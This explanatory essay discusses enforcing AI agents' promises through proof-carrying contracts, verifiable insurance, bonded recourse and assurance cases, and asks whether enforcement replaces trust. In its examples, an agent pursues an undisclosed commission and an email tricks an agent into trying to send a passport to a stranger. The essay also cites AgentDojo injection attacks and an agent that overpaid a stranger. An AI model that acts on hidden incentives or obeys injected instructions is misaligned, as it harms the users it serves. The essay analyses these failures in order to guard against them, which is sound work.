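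The agent in the example is untrustworthy. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses the booking. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It settles for the Hotel Aurora, which scores 8 and costs €900 for the first night. Later an email tricks the agent into trying to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock refuses that too. The Airlock only checks proofs, which is much easier than finding them, and doesn't detect the commission or the trick.

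The contract doesn't limit individual payments, so after spending €900 on one night, the agent can divide the remaining €1,100 between the other two nights as it likes.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's protections hold throughout for any agent, even one trying to break them. They also prove that the agency gets paid only if the agent has met the goal, and that payment or termination begins by the deadline. They don't prove that the agent will succeed. If it never finds an acceptable proof, it books nothing and the family gets its €300 back.

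These proofs rest on seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's honesty. Four are about the software. The checker must accept only valid proofs, the Airlock must run as designed, the automatic routine it runs between the agent's actions must keep to the contract, and the agent must have no other way to act. Two are about how the software relates to the world. The descriptions of the tools must cover everything that could happen during an action, and the Airlock's records must remain true. The last is that the clauses are enough to give the parties the protection they want. Some of this depends on outsiders, such as a payment company that has to respect a spending limit. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording who answers for each assumption and which risks the parties have accepted. They have not yet tested whether agents can find the necessary proofs quickly and cheaply enough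 to be useful.

If the consulate refuses the visa after the agent has booked the hotels, the family may still have to pay for the rooms. They might therefore want the clause "book only refundable rooms", as the hotel user would. For each booking *b*, let *P(b)* be the price, *R(b)* the amount that the hotel has confirmed it will return, and *T(b)* the latest time at which the user can claim it. For a stay on the 12th, the clause could be:

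For every booking *b* on record, *R(b)* = *P(b)* and *T(b)* is no earlier than 6 p.m. on the 11th.

To prove that a booking satisfies this clause, the agent would need a booking tool that sends the required terms with the request and completes the booking only if the hotel accepts them. Reading "refundable" on a web page wouldn't be enough, because the hotel might change its terms before the booking went through. With such a tool, the only possible results would be a booking on those terms or no booking, so the proof would be easy. The user would still be assuming that the hotel honours its confirmations.

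The promise "I'll cancel it if the meeting moves" is harder to enforce because an agent can break it by doing nothing. The Airlock's automatic routine can take corrective action, so the parties could have it watch the calendar and cancel the room. But they couldn't prove that the hotel would process the cancellation within an hour unless they assumed that the hotel's system always responds. Requiring the routine to send a cancellation request within an hour would be more realistic, and it matches Bergstra and Burgess's rule that an agent can promise only its own behaviour.

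### Compensating for the breach

A provider can also make a promise credible by arranging to pay a penalty if its agent breaks it, provided the expected penalty is large enough. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes such payments automatically. The paper argues that users who want compensation currently depend on a slow human process and often on logs that the provider controls. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms also cap each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

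Suppose a travel site promises that its agent will never book a non-refundable rate. The site writes the promise as a rule that software can check against a log, and sets a payout of $200 per breach. It deposits a reserve with a program on a blockchain, a public record that no single party can alter. The blockchain also stores a digital fingerprint of the rule, so the site can't quietly reword it.

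While the agent works, software logs each tool use, with its inputs and reported result, and any permission the user gives. After every entry, it sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log so far, and it regularly posts fingerprints on the blockchain. The site keeps the log itself, which may contain private data. If the site later changes an entry that a fingerprint covers, the log will no longer match that fingerprint.

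A user who finds that her room is non-refundable can file a challenge. She has to put down a bond, which discourages baseless claims. The site then has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which compares it with the fingerprints and applies the rule. If the agent broke the rule, or if the log is missing or altered, the user gets $200 and her bond back. Otherwise the site keeps her bond.

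If a provider promises to pay the user when its agent breaks a rule, nobody has to establish why the agent broke it. Hua and colleagues cite an agent that sent about $450,000 in cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked for about $320. That payment would have broken a limit on payment size whether the agent had been careless or malicious. However, the provider fixes the payout in advance, so it may cover only a small part of the user's loss.

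Hua and colleagues tested their rules on logs from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers try to mislead agents with hidden instructions. In τ³-bench, agents serve airline and shop customers, and in ClawsBench they do office work. The rules detected a violation in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one (63.6%). They detected violations in 566 (79.8%) when agents recorded information such as the user's consent as structured data instead of leaving it in the conversation. The rules raised false alarms in 6.7% of the 298 runs without violations, or 7.4% with the structured data.

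The overall detection rates are probably too optimistic for a booking agent. AgentDojo supplied 427 of the violations, and the rules caught 93% of those. One rule banned messages containing the phishing link used in an attack, which a provider could hardly have known beforehand. On the other two benchmarks, which are closer to a booking agent's work, the rules caught only 52 of 282 violations (18%), or 167 (59%) with the extra records. Three language models labeled these two benchmarks by majority vote, and their labels agreed with human annotators on 51 of 60 sampled runs.

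False alarms could also be expensive. If an agent broke its promise in 1% of runs and users challenged every run, 1,000 runs would produce about 8 correct payouts and 73 mistaken ones. Most users would challenge only when something seemed wrong, but a user who worked out when a rule misfired could collect payouts without having lost money.

The system can't help a user who never notices the breach. It is also better suited to promises not to act, such as "never book a non-refundable rate," than to promises to act, such as "I'll cancel it if the meeting moves." The five types of rule that Hua and colleagues built all restrict what an agent does, so an agent that missed the meeting change and didn't cancel wouldn't violate any of them. A provider could write a rule against failing to cancel, but the log would have to include the change to the meeting.

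Claims can also exceed the reserve. Suppose the travel site has deposited $2,000, and a faulty update causes its agent to book non-refundable rooms for 50 users. The system sets aside $200 for each claim in the order users file them, so the first ten use up the reserve. The other 40 users can still prove their claims and get their bonds back, but they don't receive their $200 until somebody adds money. Insurers usually count on their customers not all having accidents at once, but users of the same agent are exposed to the same faults.

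The site could even empty the reserve on purpose. If it found a reliable way to make its agent break the promise, it could do so in its own sessions and claim the payouts before real users did. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point out that everyone would see the empty reserve, so the site could do this only once before losing its reputation. A user can check the reserve before she starts, but the money could be gone by the time she claims.

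*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adopts a stricter rule. Its system, Recourse, allows an action only if the deposit covers all existing exposure plus the most the new action could cost. If each booking counted as exposure until its refund deadline, a site with a $2,000 deposit could have only ten $200 bookings open at a time. This protects users better but ties up more of the provider's money.

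Recourse also tries to repair the damage, for example by restoring deleted data from a backup, before compensating the user for what remains. It excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and losses above the agreed cap. In a simulation, it cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with only checking permissions and attempting repairs. A version in which one company held the money did equally well, so the benefit of the blockchain is that users don't have to rely on that company to pay.

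### Giving evidence before the agent acts

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, developers often have to justify a system before anyone uses it. They do this with an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim about the system. Tim Kelly and Rob Weaver, quoted in NASA's *Goal Structuring Notation Arguments*, describe a way to diagram such arguments that shows each claim, the evidence for it, the context it assumes and how these elements support one another. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) similarly arrange a case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

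A small case for the hotel agent might have the main claim "If the meeting moves before the refund deadline, the agent cancels the room in time." Four smaller claims could support it:

- The agent finds out about any change to the meeting within an hour. The evidence is a set of test changes to the calendar.
- The agent is running whenever a change could occur. The evidence is the scheduler's settings and a month of logs.
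- The hotel's system accepts the agent's cancellations. The evidence is 200 test cancellations.
- Nothing else could prevent a timely cancellation. The evidence is an analysis of everything that might go wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby would call the last of these a side condition. Without it, the other three could all be true and the main claim still false, for example if the agent cancelled the wrong booking. They want each step to guarantee its conclusion wherever possible, because a developer who has to fill every gap in the argument is more likely to notice the weak points.

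Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that distinguishes a claim from its opposite, which is the Bayesian test again. One measure they discuss takes the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, subtracts the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, and divides by the sum of the two. In the earlier example, "I'll do it" scores 0.03 if 90% of the agents that won't cancel say it too, and 0.81 if only 10% of them do. They generally prefer rough judgements to exact numbers, but the comparison can show that impressive evidence is worthless. For example, if the hotel has replaced its booking system since the 200 test cancellations, those tests may be almost no evidence of whether the new system will accept a cancellation.

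People who write an assurance case want to show that the system works, so they may overlook evidence that it doesn't. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask them to search for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail, and to record how they dealt with each one. Outside reviewers are another good defence, but developers usually bring them in late and only occasionally.

A user can seldom do this review herself. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes it as slow manual work that takes considerable expertise. Even some specialists interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) found the methods for assessing confidence too subjective and the results hard to interpret. For the most advanced AI systems, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends a review body with technical expertise, the power to demand information and access to the model. *Lessons from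 External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) suggests that a review team may need an outside expert just to explain how safety cases work.

*Ethical Assurance* (2021) counts accessibility and clear language among the qualities of a good assurance case. A plain summary could show the hotel user that the developer had tested cancellations but not, say, refunds in foreign currencies. She still couldn't tell whether the tests were realistic, so she would have to take a reviewer's word for it, as the caller took the receptionist's word about the rate. That word is less reliable if the only reviewer is the developer. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) warns that self-assessment makes a case "self-righteous" and weakens confidence in it.

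Proof-carrying contracts need assurance cases too, because the proofs show only what follows from the seven assumptions. Somebody still has to give evidence that the assumptions hold for a particular payment service or hotel.

### When the specification misses the point

Many promises are hard to specify. If an agent says "I'll find you a good room", a log can't be used to check whether the room is good. Hua and colleagues exclude such promises, and Recourse sends subjective disputes to an arbitrator. The travel contract instead requires a rating of at least 7 from a particular model, which gives a definite answer that may be wrong. As Ciliberto and colleagues point out, a hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the model. An assurance case could offer evidence that 80% of earlier users liked their rooms, but that evidence may not apply to a light sleeper whose room is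 above a bar.

An agent can also satisfy a precise specification and leave the user with something useless. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. The Airlock would approve the bookings even if mismatched dates made the trip impossible. Likewise, the clause about refundable rooms doesn't exclude a hotel that returns the full price in vouchers. A user who forgot to ask for a step-free room would get neither help from the proofs nor a payout.

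Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI systems to draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and look for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but the parties might not want. Before signing, the family might see an example in which they land on Tuesday but their hotel booking starts on Thursday. This could work well for mistakes that are obvious once someone points them out, but nobody has yet tested it with proof-carrying contracts. It is less likely to reveal a need that the user hasn't mentioned and the system has no reason to suspect.

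Conversely, an agent can break a rule by doing what the user wants. In one AgentDojo task, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address. The email violated Hua and colleagues' rule because the address wasn't on the list of approved recipients. With insurance, the provider might have to pay for this helpful act. A similar clause in a proof-carrying contract would have prevented the agent from sending the email.

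Strict rules therefore make most sense for matters that are easy to define and where mistakes are serious, such as a total budget or who may receive a passport. A user who tried to define a good room this strictly might take longer writing the contract than choosing the room herself.

### Does enforcement replace trust?

Ciliberto and colleagues think that the parties to a proof-carrying contract no longer need to trust the agent or each other, because they can rely on an open mechanism that anyone can check. Hobbes would have liked this idea, since he doubted that words alone could hold people to their agreements. Baier's account of trust also seems to support it. If customers count on fear of the guards to keep other shoppers from poisoning the food, they don't have to trust those shoppers. Likewise, a user protected by the Airlock doesn't have to believe that the agent has good will toward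 her or is even committed to her.

One objection is that she then has to trust the mechanism. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that meet in open settings with no shared authority. They can judge one another only by behaviour, which is easy to manipulate, so they need trustworthy infrastructure to reliably establish who is trustworthy. The widely trusted public services needed to verify agents' identities and claims don't exist yet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly points out that reputation systems meant to work without trust often have to bring back trusted authorities to be practical. Hua and colleagues' insurance also depends on an honest verifier and on a provider that installs the logging software correctly.

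This objection is correct, but it doesn't remove the benefit. Experts can examine one Airlock and thousands of people can then use it with different agents, whereas no user could examine every agent she deals with. Most users would still rely on the experts' word.

The disagreement is also partly about words. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a classification in which proofs, stakes and constraints are all forms of trust between agents. Most philosophers would call them grounds for reliance.

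A better reason to think enforcement supports trust is that it leaves some decisions to the agent. The travel contract lets the agent choose any hotel with a high enough rating, and the family can't tell from the proofs whether it looked for a good price. On Baier's account, trusting someone means leaving them this kind of discretion. Enforcement can make it easier to leave the agent discretion by limiting how much the family can lose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes trust as a private threshold that depends on the task and determines how much freedom and oversight an agent gets. A user might let an unfamiliar agent choose her hotel if it can't spend more than €2,000, but not if it has unlimited use of her credit card.

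It is less clear that enforcement helps users learn which agents deserve more freedom. An agent that behaves well when it has no alternative may behave differently when it has one. The family can read a log of only the requests that the Airlock accepted, so they would see a booking at the Aurora but not the agent's earlier attempt to book the Belvedere. The Airlock could also log refused requests. Some refused requests would be honest mistakes or failed attempts at a proof, but repeated attempts to book the agency's partner hotel would give the family good reason not to hire the agency without a contract.
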